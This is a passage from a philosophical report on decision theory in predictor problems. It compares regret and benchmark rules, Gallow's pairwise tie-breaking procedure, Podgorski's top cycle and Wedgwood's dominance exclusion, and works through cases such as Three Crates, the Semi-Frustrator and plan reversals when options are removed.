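No box is better placed than the others, so the arbitrary order of a list shouldn't make one of them the right choice. Gallow therefore considers every acceptable way of breaking the ties and permits any option that ranks first in at least one of the resulting rankings. This permits all three boxes. To rank the remaining options in a larger problem, you remove the permissible ones and run the procedure again.

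Gallow requires you to break ties using a fixed order of the options, which can be arbitrary. If A comes before B in that order and both beat C by the same amount, A's win goes higher on the list, where you are less likely to strike it out. If C instead beats both by the same amount, its win over B goes higher, so you are more likely to strike out its win over A. Gallow adds a similar consistency requirement for indifferences. Without these restrictions, adding a copy of an option could change the result, though the known example is complicated and involves seven options.

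### Options that beat every rival, and copies

If an option beats every rival in pairwise comparison, Gallow's procedure always ranks it first. The procedure could strike out one of its wins only if the option were part of a circle, which would require some rival to be at least as good as it. By the same reasoning, an option that loses to every rival always ranks last. CDT lacks the first property. In the Frustrator, someone who always starts with even odds and follows CDT would choose the $40 box over either rival alone but rank it last when all three are available.

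Comparing options in pairs removes much of the difficulty of deciding which options set the benchmark. If Newcomb's problem also lets you walk away, taking both boxes still pays more than either alternative in every state, so it beats both. In the case with Left, Right and the foolish option X, N(Left,Right) is 480 and N(Left,X) is 497,650, by this reference's own arithmetic. Left comes first with or without X, however likely you are to take X. X has no part in the comparison of Left with Right, so you don't need to define a sane option.

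Comparing options in pairs also helps with the first case of the duplicate twin, where the average favoured pressing neither button. Pressing neither beats pressing green by 45, pressing red beats pressing neither by 20, and red ties with green. The tie is the weakest result and conflicts with the other two, so you discard it and press red, which gets you $10.

The procedure does less well in the twin case where pressing neither button guarantees $60. Red beats neither by 85, neither beats green by 80, and green beats red by 20. You strike out the last result and press red, the same choice as under Wedgwood's rule after he had excluded green. The procedure stops green from distorting the comparison between red and neither, but that comparison already favours red. Anyone who finds it absurd to give up $60 for $5 therefore has an objection to N itself.

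Adding copies of an option doesn't change what Gallow's procedure recommends either. With 26 Right boxes, Left still beats each of them by 480, whereas the plain average rule switched to Right. This is obvious when Left beats all its rivals, but it needs a proof, sketched next, when the pairwise comparisons form cycles.

Let C* be a clone of C. Any other option beats or loses to both by the same amount, so every comparison with C on the list has a twin of equal strength that involves C*. Suppose you treated some twins differently, and let A be the first option for which this happens. Say you struck out the comparison of A with C but kept the comparison of A with C*. The comparison with C must have completed a circle, which reached C through an earlier comparison you had kept, between C and some option E. Because A is the first option for which the twins differ, you also kept the comparison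 between C* and E. Replacing C with C* therefore gives a matching circle, so you should have struck out the comparison of A with C* as well.

You therefore treat the clone and the original alike. A cycle that runs through the clone could run through the original instead, so adding the clone never makes you discard a result you would otherwise have kept.

### Counting only wins and losses

Podgorski settles each pair in the same way but drops the next step. He compares a decision to a sports league with no standard pitch, where each pair of teams plays once on each team's home ground. An option's home ground is the set of probabilities you would have if you chose it. The league adds the two margins to get N, but records only which of the two teams won.

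The permissible options are then those in the *top cycle*, the smallest group whose members each beat every option outside it. If one option beats all the others, it is the only member. Podgorski uses the top cycle as an illustration and leaves open whether another way of picking winners would be better. The main alternatives never permit an option outside the top cycle.

One of his examples, Reunion in Babylon, is a problem for both regret and the plain average. Death's relatives are gathering in Babylon. If Death expected you there, he has joined them, and one of them will kill you wherever you go. If he expected you in Aleppo or Damascus, you will survive if you go to the other of those two cities, but his relatives will kill you if you go to Babylon. You would especially dislike dying in Babylon.

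| | Death expected Aleppo | Death expected Damascus | Death expected Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Go to Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

We assume that Death's prediction is certain to be right. Aleppo, Damascus and Babylon then score −266, −366 and 0 under the plain average, and −900, −1,100 and 0 under regret. Under both rules, you should go to Babylon, because once you go there, you couldn't have done better. When the options are compared in pairs, Aleppo beats Damascus by 200 and Babylon by 101, so Gallow and Podgorski both say you should stay in Aleppo.

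Wedgwood would leave out Babylon, since it is never better than Aleppo and usually worse. But suppose Babylon is worth −0.99999999999 in the last column instead of −1. Nothing then dominates it, so his rule includes it and ranks it first. Podgorski finds it bizarre that such a tiny change could turn an option too foolish to consider into the one you must choose. When options are compared in pairs, the change barely affects Babylon's results.

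The two pairwise theories disagree when the options form a cycle. In the Improvement Cycle, each box beats one rival and loses to the other, so the top cycle contains all three and Podgorski permits any of them. Every other method he considers gives the same answer for a cycle of three, because the three options have identical records if you ignore the size of the wins. To choose among them, you have to consider that size, as Gallow does.

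It is hard to ignore size in Three Crates, a case that Podgorski takes from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden. The predictor is perfect:

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take B | $1,001 | $0 | $0 |
| Take C | $0 | $1 | $0 |

Crate B beats crate A by 1, C beats B by 1, and A beats C by 1,000. Hare and Hedden use this example to argue against CDT, because C is the only ratifiable option and they think a self-aware follower of CDT would have to take it. Podgorski permits all three crates. He argues that none seems unequivocally better than the others, and says this is about the worst case for his theory.

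Gallow's procedure gives a more definite answer. You accept A over C first, and then face a tie between the two results worth 1. Depending on which you put first, the ranking is B, A, C or A, C, B, so you may take A or B but not C. This seems better, because if you take C, you get nothing and your choice makes no difference, whereas if you take A, you get $1,000 that C wouldn't have given you. A two-boxer who allows B must also accept getting nothing from that crate, but only for the reason that already applies in Newcomb's problem, which is that B is never worse than A and might be a dollar better.

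Podgorski's theory has the advantage of more stable verdicts. Under the top cycle, adding an option that turns out to be impermissible never changes which other options are permissible. Gallow's procedure doesn't guarantee this. In the Improvement Cycle, R beats P by 15 if they are your only options. If you add Q, the procedure permits only P and ranks R last, even though Q is impermissible.

Podgorski thinks it is especially implausible for a new option to turn a forbidden choice into a required one. His example against Sum Theory adds a dominated option. Q isn't dominated, so the objection is weaker here. Gallow can say that Q matters because it gives you two strong reasons that conflict with the weak reason to prefer R. But you had the weak reason all along, and nothing about P or R has changed. Gallow's procedure can even choose an option that another beats in every state, because it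 treats that advantage as a reason like any other, which stronger reasons can override.

### Options as voters

Tideman's method can rank options, but it raises a worry from voting theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports that results in the field suggest no voting method is best in every situation. Briggs argues in *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’* that decision rules have the same kind of problem.

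As Podgorski explains the idea, each option is both a candidate and a voter. You can think of option A's voter as yourself, with the beliefs you would have after choosing A. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxing voter believes the million is there and the two-boxing voter believes it isn't, but both think two-boxing is $1,000 better, so they vote for it unanimously. In the Psychopath Button case, the voter who presses prefers not pressing by 90, and the voter who doesn't press prefers pressing by 10.

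Podgorski restates Briggs's result as a conflict between two conditions on a ranking:

- **Unanimity:** if at least one voter prefers A to B and no voter prefers B to A, then A ranks above B.
- **Self-sovereignty:** how A ranks against B depends only on how the voters for A and B value the options, and other voters' opinions make no difference.

Unanimity is attractive because it is close to the dominance argument for taking two boxes. Self-sovereignty is plausible because, if you are going to choose A or B, you won't have the evidence that choosing C would give you.

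But no ranking can always satisfy both. Suppose the voters for A and B both think A and B are equally good, while the voter for C prefers A. Unanimity requires A to rank above B. Now let the voter for C prefer B instead. Unanimity requires B to rank above A, but the voters for A and B still think A and B are equally good, so self-sovereignty requires A to stay above B.

Knowing how strongly the voters feel doesn't help in this example, because two voters are indifferent and the third can prefer either option by any amount. It can help with voting paradoxes that arise because ballots record only an order of preference, since a decision theory can also use the size of the differences.

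EDT satisfies self-sovereignty because it uses only each voter's valuation of their own option, but it violates unanimity in Newcomb's problem. The plain average also satisfies self-sovereignty but violates unanimity, for instance in Reunion in Babylon, where no voter prefers Babylon to Aleppo and two prefer Aleppo. CDT satisfies unanimity as long as you give every option some chance, but it violates self-sovereignty because the voter for C affects how A and B compare. Gallow's comparison of A with B uses only the voters for A and B, but his final ranking also depends on other voters. In the Improvement Cycle, P ranks above R partly because of what you would believe if you took Q.

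Podgorski proves a related result, which he calls the Self-Esteem Theorem. Suppose each option gets an overall score based on how the voters value the options, and a third option never affects which of two others scores higher. Then the comparison between two options can depend only on how each voter values their own option.

The proof takes any two options, A and B, and adds a third, C. Let the voters for A and C both value A and C at the same amount, p. A and C are then indistinguishable when compared alone, so they must have equal scores and compare with B in the same way. You can still choose how much the voter for C values B and how much the voter for B values C, but C must compare with B just as A does whatever you choose. So those values can't affect the comparison, which can depend only on each option's value to its own voter.

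An option's value to its own voter is its EDT value. Apart from odd rules, such as one that gives every option the same score, this leaves only EDT, which recommends one-boxing. Anyone who wants to take two boxes must either let third options affect the comparison or give up on a single score. Podgorski gives up the single score. In his theory, a third option never changes the result of a pairwise comparison, but it can change which choices are permissible. In Three Crates, for example, A is permissible only because C is available.

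Wedgwood can reply that he never accepted that two options must keep the same ranking when you add a third, and that he prevents the worst results by excluding dominated options. Podgorski objects that EDT would also take two boxes if you first excluded one-boxing.

Leaving out dominated options restores unanimity but gives up self-sovereignty. In the example with indifferent voters, Wedgwood would leave out B if the voter for C preferred A, and leave out A if that voter preferred B. With a perfect predictor, he would exclude an option because of a state you could be certain you weren't in if you chose either A or B. The exclusion doesn't affect what you would receive in this example, since A and B are equally good unless you choose C. It does affect what you would receive in Reunion in Babylon, where almost everyone would want the rule to exclude Babylon.

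## Testing a verdict against dominance and known best options

You can't judge a rule by its own scores, so it helps to have checks that don't use them. You can ask whether another option has a better outcome in every state, and whether you could know that another option is best. Some philosophers also ask whether you would regret the choice as soon as you made it. They disagree about how much it matters if a recommendation fails one of these checks.

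### Is the chosen option dominated?

To run this check, compare the chosen option with each alternative in turn, using states that your choice can't affect.

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe an extortionist in a car park who will smash your windshield unless you pay him $10. If you list the states as "smashed" and "intact", not paying is $10 better in both. But you should obviously pay $10 to avoid spending $1,000 on a new windshield.

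With two options, the midpoint rule can't choose a dominated one, because in every state the better option has a positive surplus and the worse one has a negative surplus.

This protection disappears when a third option helps to set the benchmark. For any shared benchmark,

S(A) − S(B) = the sum over K of P(K|B) × [V(A,K) − V(B,K)] + the sum over K of [P(K|A) − P(K|B)] × [V(A,K) − b(K)]

If A dominates B, the first sum is positive. The second sum depends on how A compares with the benchmark in the states that each choice makes likely, and a third option can make it as negative as you like. In the twin case where pressing neither button guarantees $60, comparing pressing neither with pressing green gives a first sum of 60 and a second of −70, so the plain average favours green by 10.

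An example devised for this report shows how bad this can get. A perfect predictor has forecast which of three boxes you will take:

| | A or C predicted | B predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | $10 | $10 |
| Take B | $9 | $9 |
| Take C | $8 | −$100 |
| Plain average | $9 | −$27 |

A scores +1, C scores −1 and B scores +36. The rule therefore recommends B, a guaranteed $9, over a guaranteed $10, because C would have been terrible in the state that taking B reveals.

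This verdict seems indefensible. Spencer and Wells reject the general ban on dominated options, but they accept that if you can see that one option dominates all the others, you should take it. The regret rule satisfies this weaker principle, since an option that is best in every state has no regret and every other option has some. Gallow's procedure satisfies it too, because such an option beats every rival in a pairwise comparison. Wedgwood's exclusion of dominated options also fixes this case by removing B and C.

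### The Semi-Frustrator

Dominance is more controversial when the dominating option is a bad choice. Spencer and Wells's Semi-Frustrator is such a case, and Gallow gives a version that is easier to calculate.

You point to a black box or a white box and receive its contents. A predictor put $100 in the box it expected you not to point to and left the other empty. If you point with your left hand, you can be certain that it predicted correctly. If you point with your right hand, there is only an even chance that it did, perhaps because it scanned only half of your brain. Using your right hand costs a small fee, d.

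| | Black predicted | White predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Left hand, black box | $0 | $100 |
| Left hand, white box | $100 | $0 |
| Right hand, black box | −d | $100 − d |
| Right hand, white box | $100 − d | −d |
| Best value | $100 | $100 |
| Plain average | $50 − d/2 | $50 − d/2 |

Pointing to a box with your right hand always gets you d less than pointing to the same box with your left, so both right-hand options are dominated. But if you use your left hand, you are certain to get nothing. Using your right hand in effect buys you, for a fee of d, a coin toss that the predictor can't foresee, so you get $50 − d on average.

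By this report's own arithmetic, the scores are:

| | Plain average | Best value (regret) |
|---|---|---|
| Left hand, either box | −50 + d/2 | −100 |
| Right hand, either box | −d/2 | −50 − d |

The right hand leads by 50 − d under both benchmarks, so both rules choose it whenever the fee d is below $50, even though it is dominated. EDT gives the right hand the same lead because each benchmark is the same in both states.

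CDT recommends pointing with your left hand, never your right, to whichever box you currently think is more likely to hold the money. But once you decide to do that, you can be certain that the money is in the other box.

In Spencer and Wells's original version, the hands are reversed and the predictor is less accurate. Pressing a button with your right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones. The expected payoff is $15 for the right hand and $50 for the left. The right and left hands score −37.5 and −2.5 under the average rule, and −90 and −55 under the regret rule, so both rules again favour the dominated hand, here the left.

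Wedgwood's exclusion of dominated options reverses the recommendation. In Gallow's version, it removes both right-hand options. The benchmark for the remaining two is $50 in each state, so they tie at −50, and you may point to either box with your left hand. With a fee of $1, you give up $49 on average to avoid a dominated choice.

The exclusion is as fragile here as in Reunion in Babylon. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the fee collector has gone home and left a dollar for anyone who uses their right hand, the exclusion no longer applies and the rule switches to the right hand.

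### Can it be rational to choose a dominated option?

Gallow thinks you should use your right hand. He accepts that there is always an objection to a dominated option, since you know that another option would do more good. But in this case a similar objection applies to the option that dominates it, because if you point to the black box with your left hand, you can be certain that the white box holds $100. Every option has a better alternative once you choose it, so he concludes that having one needn't count against any of them.

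He compares this to an offer from God to spend as many days in heaven as you like, provided you name a finite number. Whatever number you name, a higher one would have been better. You still have to name one, so it can't always be wrong to choose a dominated option.

The comparison is imperfect because the heaven case has infinitely many options. A finite list always has at least one undominated option, and here both left-hand options are undominated. Spencer and Wells quote a version of the dominance principle from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that accounts for this difference. It rules out an option only if some alternative is guaranteed to be better and nothing is guaranteed to be better than that alternative. It therefore permits naming a number in heaven but forbids using your right hand.

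A defender of dominance can add that the argument against using your right hand is the same as the one against taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Whichever box holds the money, using your right hand costs you d and gains you nothing. If left-handers end up poorer, it is because the predictor disadvantages them, much as it does two-boxers.

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, so they need to explain why the cases differ. Their simpler explanation is that one-boxers get rich because they choose in rooms that contain over a million dollars, while two-boxers choose in rooms that contain $1,000. In the Semi-Frustrator, every room contains the same amount, so the people who do better must be choosing better.

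Their other explanation is that CDT can't guide you in the Semi-Frustrator. In Newcomb's problem, you can be confident that you will take both boxes and also that CDT favours this. In the Semi-Frustrator, once you are confident which option you will choose, you can be confident that CDT favours a different one. Spencer and Wells think CDT's values are relevant to what you should do only if they can guide you in this way.

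This defence is better than the comparison with heaven because it explains why the dominating option doesn't help. You can know that your left hand would save you the fee, but you can't use it to get the $100. Someone who thinks dominance is decisive can still reject the defence, since it makes the reason against the right hand depend on whether you could act on that reason.

Gallow's own procedure supports the judgment that you should use your right hand, the dominated choice, only when the fee is fairly small. If the fee is d dollars, the reason to prefer the right hand at one box to the left hand at the other has a strength of 100 − 2d, and the reason to avoid the fee has a strength of 2d. By this report's arithmetic, the second reason is stronger once the fee exceeds $25. With a fee of $30, under the procedure, you should use your left hand and get nothing, although your right hand would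 get you $20 on average.

Defenders of CDT have another reply to the Frustrator, the related case in which CDT never favours the guaranteed $40. In *Risk averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, Solomon argues that the appeal of the $40 comes from risk aversion. Causal decision theorists can then treat this appeal as they treat other cases of risk aversion, by either allowing for risk aversion in their theory or explaining it away.

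Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain why you would want to use your right hand in the Semi-Frustrator. On your current beliefs, pointing to the black box with either hand is the same gamble, except that using your right hand costs d more whatever the outcome. Caution gives you no reason to pay more for the same gamble. If you still want to use your right hand, it must be because of what using it would tell you about the prediction.

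### Could you know that another option is best?

An option can be best even when you can't tell that it is. Spencer and Wells imagine a firefighter who has worked out the expected value of entering a building by each of three doors but has lost her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that one of the other two scored 10 and the other 0, but not which. She has no time to work it out again, so she should take the middle door. She should do so even if the right-hand door in fact dominates the others, as long as she can't tell that it does.

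The second check is therefore whether you could know that some other option has the best outcome in your actual state. If you could, it seems strange for a rule to forbid taking it.

But another of their cases shows that even this knowledge isn't always enough. Four boxes stand in a row. The two in the middle each hold $9. One of the outer boxes holds $10 and the other is empty. The $10 is in the far-right box if the predictor expected you to take either of the two left boxes, and in the far-left box if it expected you to take either of the two right boxes.

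If you are confident that you will take the middle-left box, you can infer that the $10 is in the far-right box, so you know which option is best. But if you decide to take the far-right box, you should expect the predictor to have foreseen this and put the $10 at the other end. Spencer and Wells think you should take one of the $9 boxes. With a perfect predictor, the plain average also favors these boxes, scoring each middle box at 2 and each outer box at −7. The regret rule scores each middle box at −1 and each outer box at −10.

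They call knowledge *stable* if you would still have it supposing you choose the option in question. Their principle is that if you can stably know that one option is uniquely best, you are rationally required to choose it. This gives them an argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem that doesn't assume dominated options are always wrong. You know that taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, and you still know this if you decide to take both.

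Jack Spencer, one of the two, objects that graded ratifiability, Barnett's rule for comparing two options, can forbid you from knowingly choosing the best one. The reconstruction below is this report's own. It uses Spencer and Wells's principle and a new example with an almost perfect predictor:

| | Oak box predicted | Pine box predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take the oak box | $100 | $0 |
| Take the pine box | $0 | $300 |

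Suppose you have taken the oak box every time you have played this game, and you know that you are about to do so again. The argument goes as follows:

1. If you can know that an option is best, and would still know it if you chose that option, you may choose it.
2. You know that you will take the oak box, so you can know that the predictor foresaw this. The oak box therefore holds $100 and the pine box is empty.
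3. Supposing that you take the oak box doesn't undermine this knowledge.
4. You may therefore take the oak box.
5. Graded ratifiability scores the oak box at 100 and the pine box at 300, whatever you expect to do, so it forbids you to take the oak box.
6. Graded ratifiability is therefore false.

The midpoint rule has the same problem, because it always agrees with graded ratifiability when there are only two options. CDT doesn't have this problem, since it favours the oak box if you are more than 75% sure that you will take it.

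You could resist the argument at the second step. James Joyce, in a passage that Gallow quotes, holds that someone who is still deciding may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, and that she "can readjust her probabilities for her currently available acts at will". If so, your record of taking the oak box doesn't settle what you will do this time, and you don't yet know which box holds the money. Spencer and Wells deny that deliberating stops you from predicting your own choice, and it seems possible to know that you are about to do what you always do.

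Rejecting the first premise is more promising. You know that the oak box is best only because you know that you will take it. If you suppose instead that you take the pine box, you should expect to find $300 there. A defender of graded ratifiability could therefore require that you still know an option is best whichever option you suppose you take. The oak box fails this stricter test, but two-boxing passes it, because you know that two-boxing is better whether you take one box or two.

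The midpoint rule also satisfies the stricter principle when there are two options. If, whichever option you chose, you would know that A is best, then A has a positive surplus in every state that either choice leaves open, so the rule must favour A.

The midpoint rule still takes account of other evidence about where the money is. If a friend looks inside and tells you that the oak box holds $100, the probability of that state is 1 whichever box you take, so the rule favours the oak box by 100. It conflicts with your knowledge only when that knowledge depends on a forecast of your own choice.

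The stricter principle requires giving up the claim, which sounds obvious, that you may always take what you know to be the best option. If the money is in the oak box and you switch at the last moment, you get nothing. But Spencer and Wells's principle has drawbacks too. They think that someone in their version of Three Shells who is highly confident of opening the $1 shell is required to open it. If that seems wrong, you have a reason to doubt that this kind of knowledge should decide what you choose.

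Another reply is to question what "best" means. Spencer and Wells report that Arif Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, suggests measuring an option by the value you would expect it to have if you knew every fact about which your choice gives you no evidence. In the oak and pine case, your choice is evidence about what both boxes contain, so this measure does not assume that you know their contents. The pine box is then best, with an expected value of nearly $300.

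Spencer and Wells object that Ahmed's measure gives strange results in other cases. It ranks the $40 best even when one of the Frustrator's boxes holds $100. Benchmark theorists have another reason not to adopt it, because it also ranks one-boxing best in Newcomb's problem.

### Does foreseeable regret count against a choice?

Benchmark rules take into account the regret that a choice would give you reason to feel. Pruss's immediate regret principle goes further and rules out any decision that you would have reason to regret as soon as you knew you had made it.

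The principle supports two-boxing, because only one-boxers have something to regret. But it rules out both options in the Psychopath Button case and all four in the Semi-Frustrator. In the latter, even if you use your right hand, you know that using your left would have saved you the fee.

Pruss was inclined to reject the principle, but he also considered that there might be real dilemmas in which every option is irrational. That is hard to accept in the Semi-Frustrator, because losing a small fee would then be as irrational as losing $100.

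Pruss's weaker principle, that learning you made a decision *rationally* can't require you to regret it, can be read in two ways, and he finds both versions plausible. If "rationally" means only that the decision was rational, the principle implies that one-boxing isn't rational. If it means that the decision was rationally required, the principle implies only that one-boxing isn't required, so it may still be permitted. The second version makes better sense of his claim that taking either box is neither rational nor irrational when the predictor puts $1,000 in the one it expects you not to take. The claim could then mean that you may take either box and aren't required to take a particular one. But the second version is too weak to settle what you should do in Newcomb's problem.

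Joyce's defence of CDT allows you to choose something you know you will regret. Gallow lists him among the philosophers who think you should deliberate until your options look equally good. Paul's options look equally good when he is 10% likely to press the button. On one version of the view, Paul may then pick either option.

If Paul picks pressing, he will immediately have reason to regret it, because he can then be almost certain that he is a psychopath. A causal decision theorist can reply that Paul gets this evidence only by choosing, and that neither option was better on the evidence he had when he decided. He regrets pressing because he has learned something bad, and a reasonable decision can have that result.

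Gallow's complaint that CDT ignores foreseeable evidence applies here too, so Paul's regret isn't like that of someone who bets sensibly and loses.

In a calculation made for this report, suppose that 100 people are in Paul's position and that, as before, each is a psychopath if and only if they press.

| | Loss from pressing | Loss from not pressing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 press and 90 don't | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
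| Nobody presses | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Everybody presses | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

With a loss of 90 for each person who presses and 10 for each who doesn't, the two groups' total losses are equal when 10 people press, so CDT is indifferent at that point. But the combined loss is lower if nobody presses.

Joyce's side can object that the two groups differ in a way that nobody's decision caused, since the first contains ten psychopaths and the second contains none. The table counts only what people lost by not choosing the other option, so it leaves out how well off each group was to begin with. But the number of psychopaths in the table still changes with the number of people who press, and a causal decision theorist thinks Paul should hold the number of psychopaths fixed when he decides.

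The absence of regret doesn't show that a choice was good. In Pruss's fee case, the $100 is in whichever box the predictor expected you to take, and taking box A costs $10. You will be glad you took A even though the fee was pointless. CDT can also recommend paying it. If you start out 75% sure you will take A, as Pruss supposes, A is worth about $65 after the fee and B about $25.

Spencer and Wells make a related point about ratifiability, which they think doesn't make an option any more worth choosing.

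Regret is more useful when you measure its size. In another of Pruss's examples, box A holds $60 if the predictor expected you to take B and $10 otherwise. Box B holds $50 if the predictor expected you to take A and nothing otherwise. You will regret taking either, so the immediate regret principle can't separate them. Pruss thinks A is right because it always contains an extra $10, and the boxes would otherwise be equally good. You miss out on $40 if you take A and $60 if you take B, so the midpoint rule favours A by $10.

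## How losing an option can overturn a plan

The checks so far apply to one choice from a fixed list. You can also test a rule by shortening the list. If you would choose P from P, Q and R, it seems you should still choose P when Q is no longer available, because you weren't going to choose Q anyway.

The principle is that removing an option you wouldn't have chosen should not change what you choose. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* repeats a story attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A man offered steak or chicken asks for steak. When the waiter adds that there is also fish, he switches to chicken. In reverse, the man wants chicken from the full menu, then switches to steak because the fish has run out.

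This principle is usually called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, though several other principles share that name. In Gallow's formulation, adding an irrelevant option can't make a forbidden choice permissible.

### Wedgwood's three boxes

Wedgwood accepts that his rule breaks the principle, and gives an example to show that it must. You can take one of three boxes. Either only B has money in it, or A and C do:

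| | Money in B | Money in A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $900 |
| Take B | $2,000 | $0 |
| Take C | $0 | $1,800 |

If you take A or B, there is a 90% chance that the money is in A and C. If you take C, there is a 90% chance that it is in B.

When only A and B are available, the midpoint is $1,000 if the money is in B and $450 if it isn't, so A's surplus is −$1,000 or +$450. A's expected surplus is 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 450 = 305, and B's is −305. The table gives the scores for every pair. The last row, which uses the plain average of all three boxes, is this report's own calculation.

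| Boxes available | A scores | B scores | C scores | The rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 305 | −305 | | A |
| B and C | | −710 | −810 | B |
| A and C | −405 | | 45 | C |
| All three | −67 | −677 | −510 | A |

With all three boxes available, the rule chooses A. If you remove B, which came last, it chooses C.

Changing the benchmark for the full list wouldn't help. If the rule selected B from all three boxes, removing C would make it switch to A. If it selected C, removing A would make it switch to B. Permitting all three would still violate Gallow's form of the principle, since each box is forbidden in one of the pairs. The rule could satisfy the principle only by forbidding all three.

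By Wedgwood's own standards, the example wrongly includes A in the full list. C never pays less than A and sometimes pays $900 more, so A is weakly dominated. Without A, the rule would select B over C. But it still violates the principle, because if C is removed, A is no longer dominated and the rule switches from B to A.

The regret rule produces the same cycle. By this report's own calculation, it also chooses A from all three boxes, with a score of −1,010, and C when only A and C are available.

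### Is a shorter list a different situation?

Wedgwood says the example doesn't undermine his theory, because he counts a choice from a shorter list as a different situation. He thinks a ranking for the situation you are in is enough to guide your choice. He also agrees with Amartya Sen, who argued that the principle isn't a requirement of "internal consistency of choice" that you could establish in advance.

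Cases like Sen's do show that adding an option can reasonably change your choice among the others. In one that Gallow adapts, your boss offers you a drink at her house. If the choice is soda or beer, you take soda to avoid looking like a drunkard. If she also offers whiskey, you take beer, because soda might now look too prim. There is nothing wrong with switching, because the offer of whiskey changes the impression a beer would give and is evidence of how your boss will react to it.

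In the three-box case, by contrast, removing B changes neither what A and C pay nor what you can infer about the money from taking either one. So Sen's point shows that the principle doesn't hold for every choice, but Wedgwood still needs a reason to think it doesn't apply to these boxes.

He could say that your beliefs change when B is removed, because you are then certain that you won't take it. Gallow considers this kind of answer on behalf of CDT and rejects it. If a difference in how likely you are to choose each option were enough to make a new situation, the principle would never apply to anyone who gives every option some chance of being chosen. If situations were instead distinguished by how likely you think each state is, merely thinking about a decision in a predictor problem would replace it with a different one, because those probabilities change as you make up your mind.

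Gallow counts a new option as relevant if it forms a circle of pairwise preferences with the old ones. If you prefer B to A when those are the only two options, adding an option C that beats B and loses to A gives you an indirect reason to prefer A to B. The principle then applies only to added options that create no such circle, and his theory always satisfies it.

This narrower principle excuses Wedgwood's three boxes, because they form a circle, but not the benchmark rules in general. The earlier case had the Left and Right boxes and the foolish option X, which wins $2,000 or loses a million. When the options are compared in pairs, using either regret or the midpoint, Left beats Right and both beat X, so there is no circle. Yet regret and the plain average lead you to choose Right when X is available and Left when it isn't. Nothing in Gallow's account makes X relevant, and X affects only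 the benchmark.

### From a shorter list to a broken plan

A defender of the rule might not mind violating the principle if people faced only one list at a time. But you can turn any violation into a sequence of choices by offering the unchosen option first, on its own, and leaving the rest for later.

Take the boxes P, Q and R from the Improvement Cycle, where the predictor put $50 in R if it expected you to take P, $150 in P if it expected Q, and $100 in Q if it expected R. You now choose in two steps:

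1. Take Q, or pass.
2. If you passed, take P or R.

The predictor forecast only which box you would end up with, and is right 80% of the time, as before. Passing gives you no evidence beyond what your final box will give you. You learn nothing between the two steps, the money stays where it is, and you always want as much of it as you can get.

At the outset there are three plans, each ending with a different box, so the scores for the full list apply. After you pass, only P and R remain. The new scores are this report's own arithmetic:

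| Rule | P at the outset | R at the outset | P after passing | R after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | −50 | −95 | −40 | −15 |
| Plain average | −6.7 | −28.3 | −12.5 | −5 |
| EDT | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

Under regret, the best plan is to pass and then take P, but once you have passed, the best choice under the same rule is R. The plain average reverses in the same way, and so does Gallow's procedure, which ranks R above P only when Q is unavailable. This is dynamic inconsistency, because you depart from the plan you ranked best although your aims haven't changed.

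The reversal happens because Q may contain $100. While Q is available, that $100 is the best value in the state where the predictor expected R. You have an 80% chance of being in that state if you take R and a 10% chance if you take P, so Q adds 80 to R's expected regret and 10 to P's. Removing Q takes away both amounts, which is enough to put R ahead.

EDT doesn't reverse, because it scores each box without looking at the others.

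Regret can overturn a plan without a predictor as well. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, uses an older version of the regret rule, in which you have no probabilities and choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. His example has two states and three options:

| | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Largest regret, with h available | Largest regret, without h |
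|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| g | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| h | −1 | 5 | 5 | |

You choose f from the full list. But if you first have to decide whether to take h, and you turn it down planning to take f, you will then take g instead.

Nothing would reverse here if you used expected regret and the states had the same probabilities whichever option you chose, because the rule would then agree with CDT and rank each option by its expected value. So under the expected regret rule, the order of the list matters only because your choice is evidence about the state.

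Hayashi also proves a more general result, that full consistency requires your choices never to depend on which other options are available. He counts you as fully consistent only if what you would choose at each point, if your choice were final, is always the same. The result assumes that you ignore options you have already given up, as the scores after passing do. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) describes the reasoning behind this assumption, that only the opportunities you still have should matter, but also notes that people sometimes regret those they have lost.

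Hayashi traces the worry to the statistician Herman Chernoff, who objected that if your choices depend on the menu, what you end up with depends on the order in which you eliminate the alternatives. For example, in pairs, the regret rule has you choose P over Q, Q over R and R over P. You therefore end up with R if you discard Q first, P if you discard R first, and Q if you discard P first.

### What you would do if you saw the switch coming

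So far, you have passed on Q because you wrongly expected to take P. Suppose instead that you know you will follow the regret rule at the second step. Then you know that passing on Q leads to R, so at the first step you are really choosing between Q and R.

The regret rule doesn't say how to make this choice, because it needs a benchmark and there are two candidates. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) raises the problem for any rule that depends on the menu: when you compare the plans you would actually carry out, do you measure them against those plans alone or against all the plans? Here it decides the outcome, by this report's own arithmetic:

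| Plans that set the benchmark | Q scores | R scores | You end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | −125 | −95 | R |
| Only the two you would carry out | −5 | −80 | Q |

If you count only the plans you would carry out, you take Q, the box that the regret rule ranked last at the outset. Gallow's procedure also leads you to take Q, which beats R by 80. Whichever benchmark you use, you don't get P, which you ranked first and could have taken for free.

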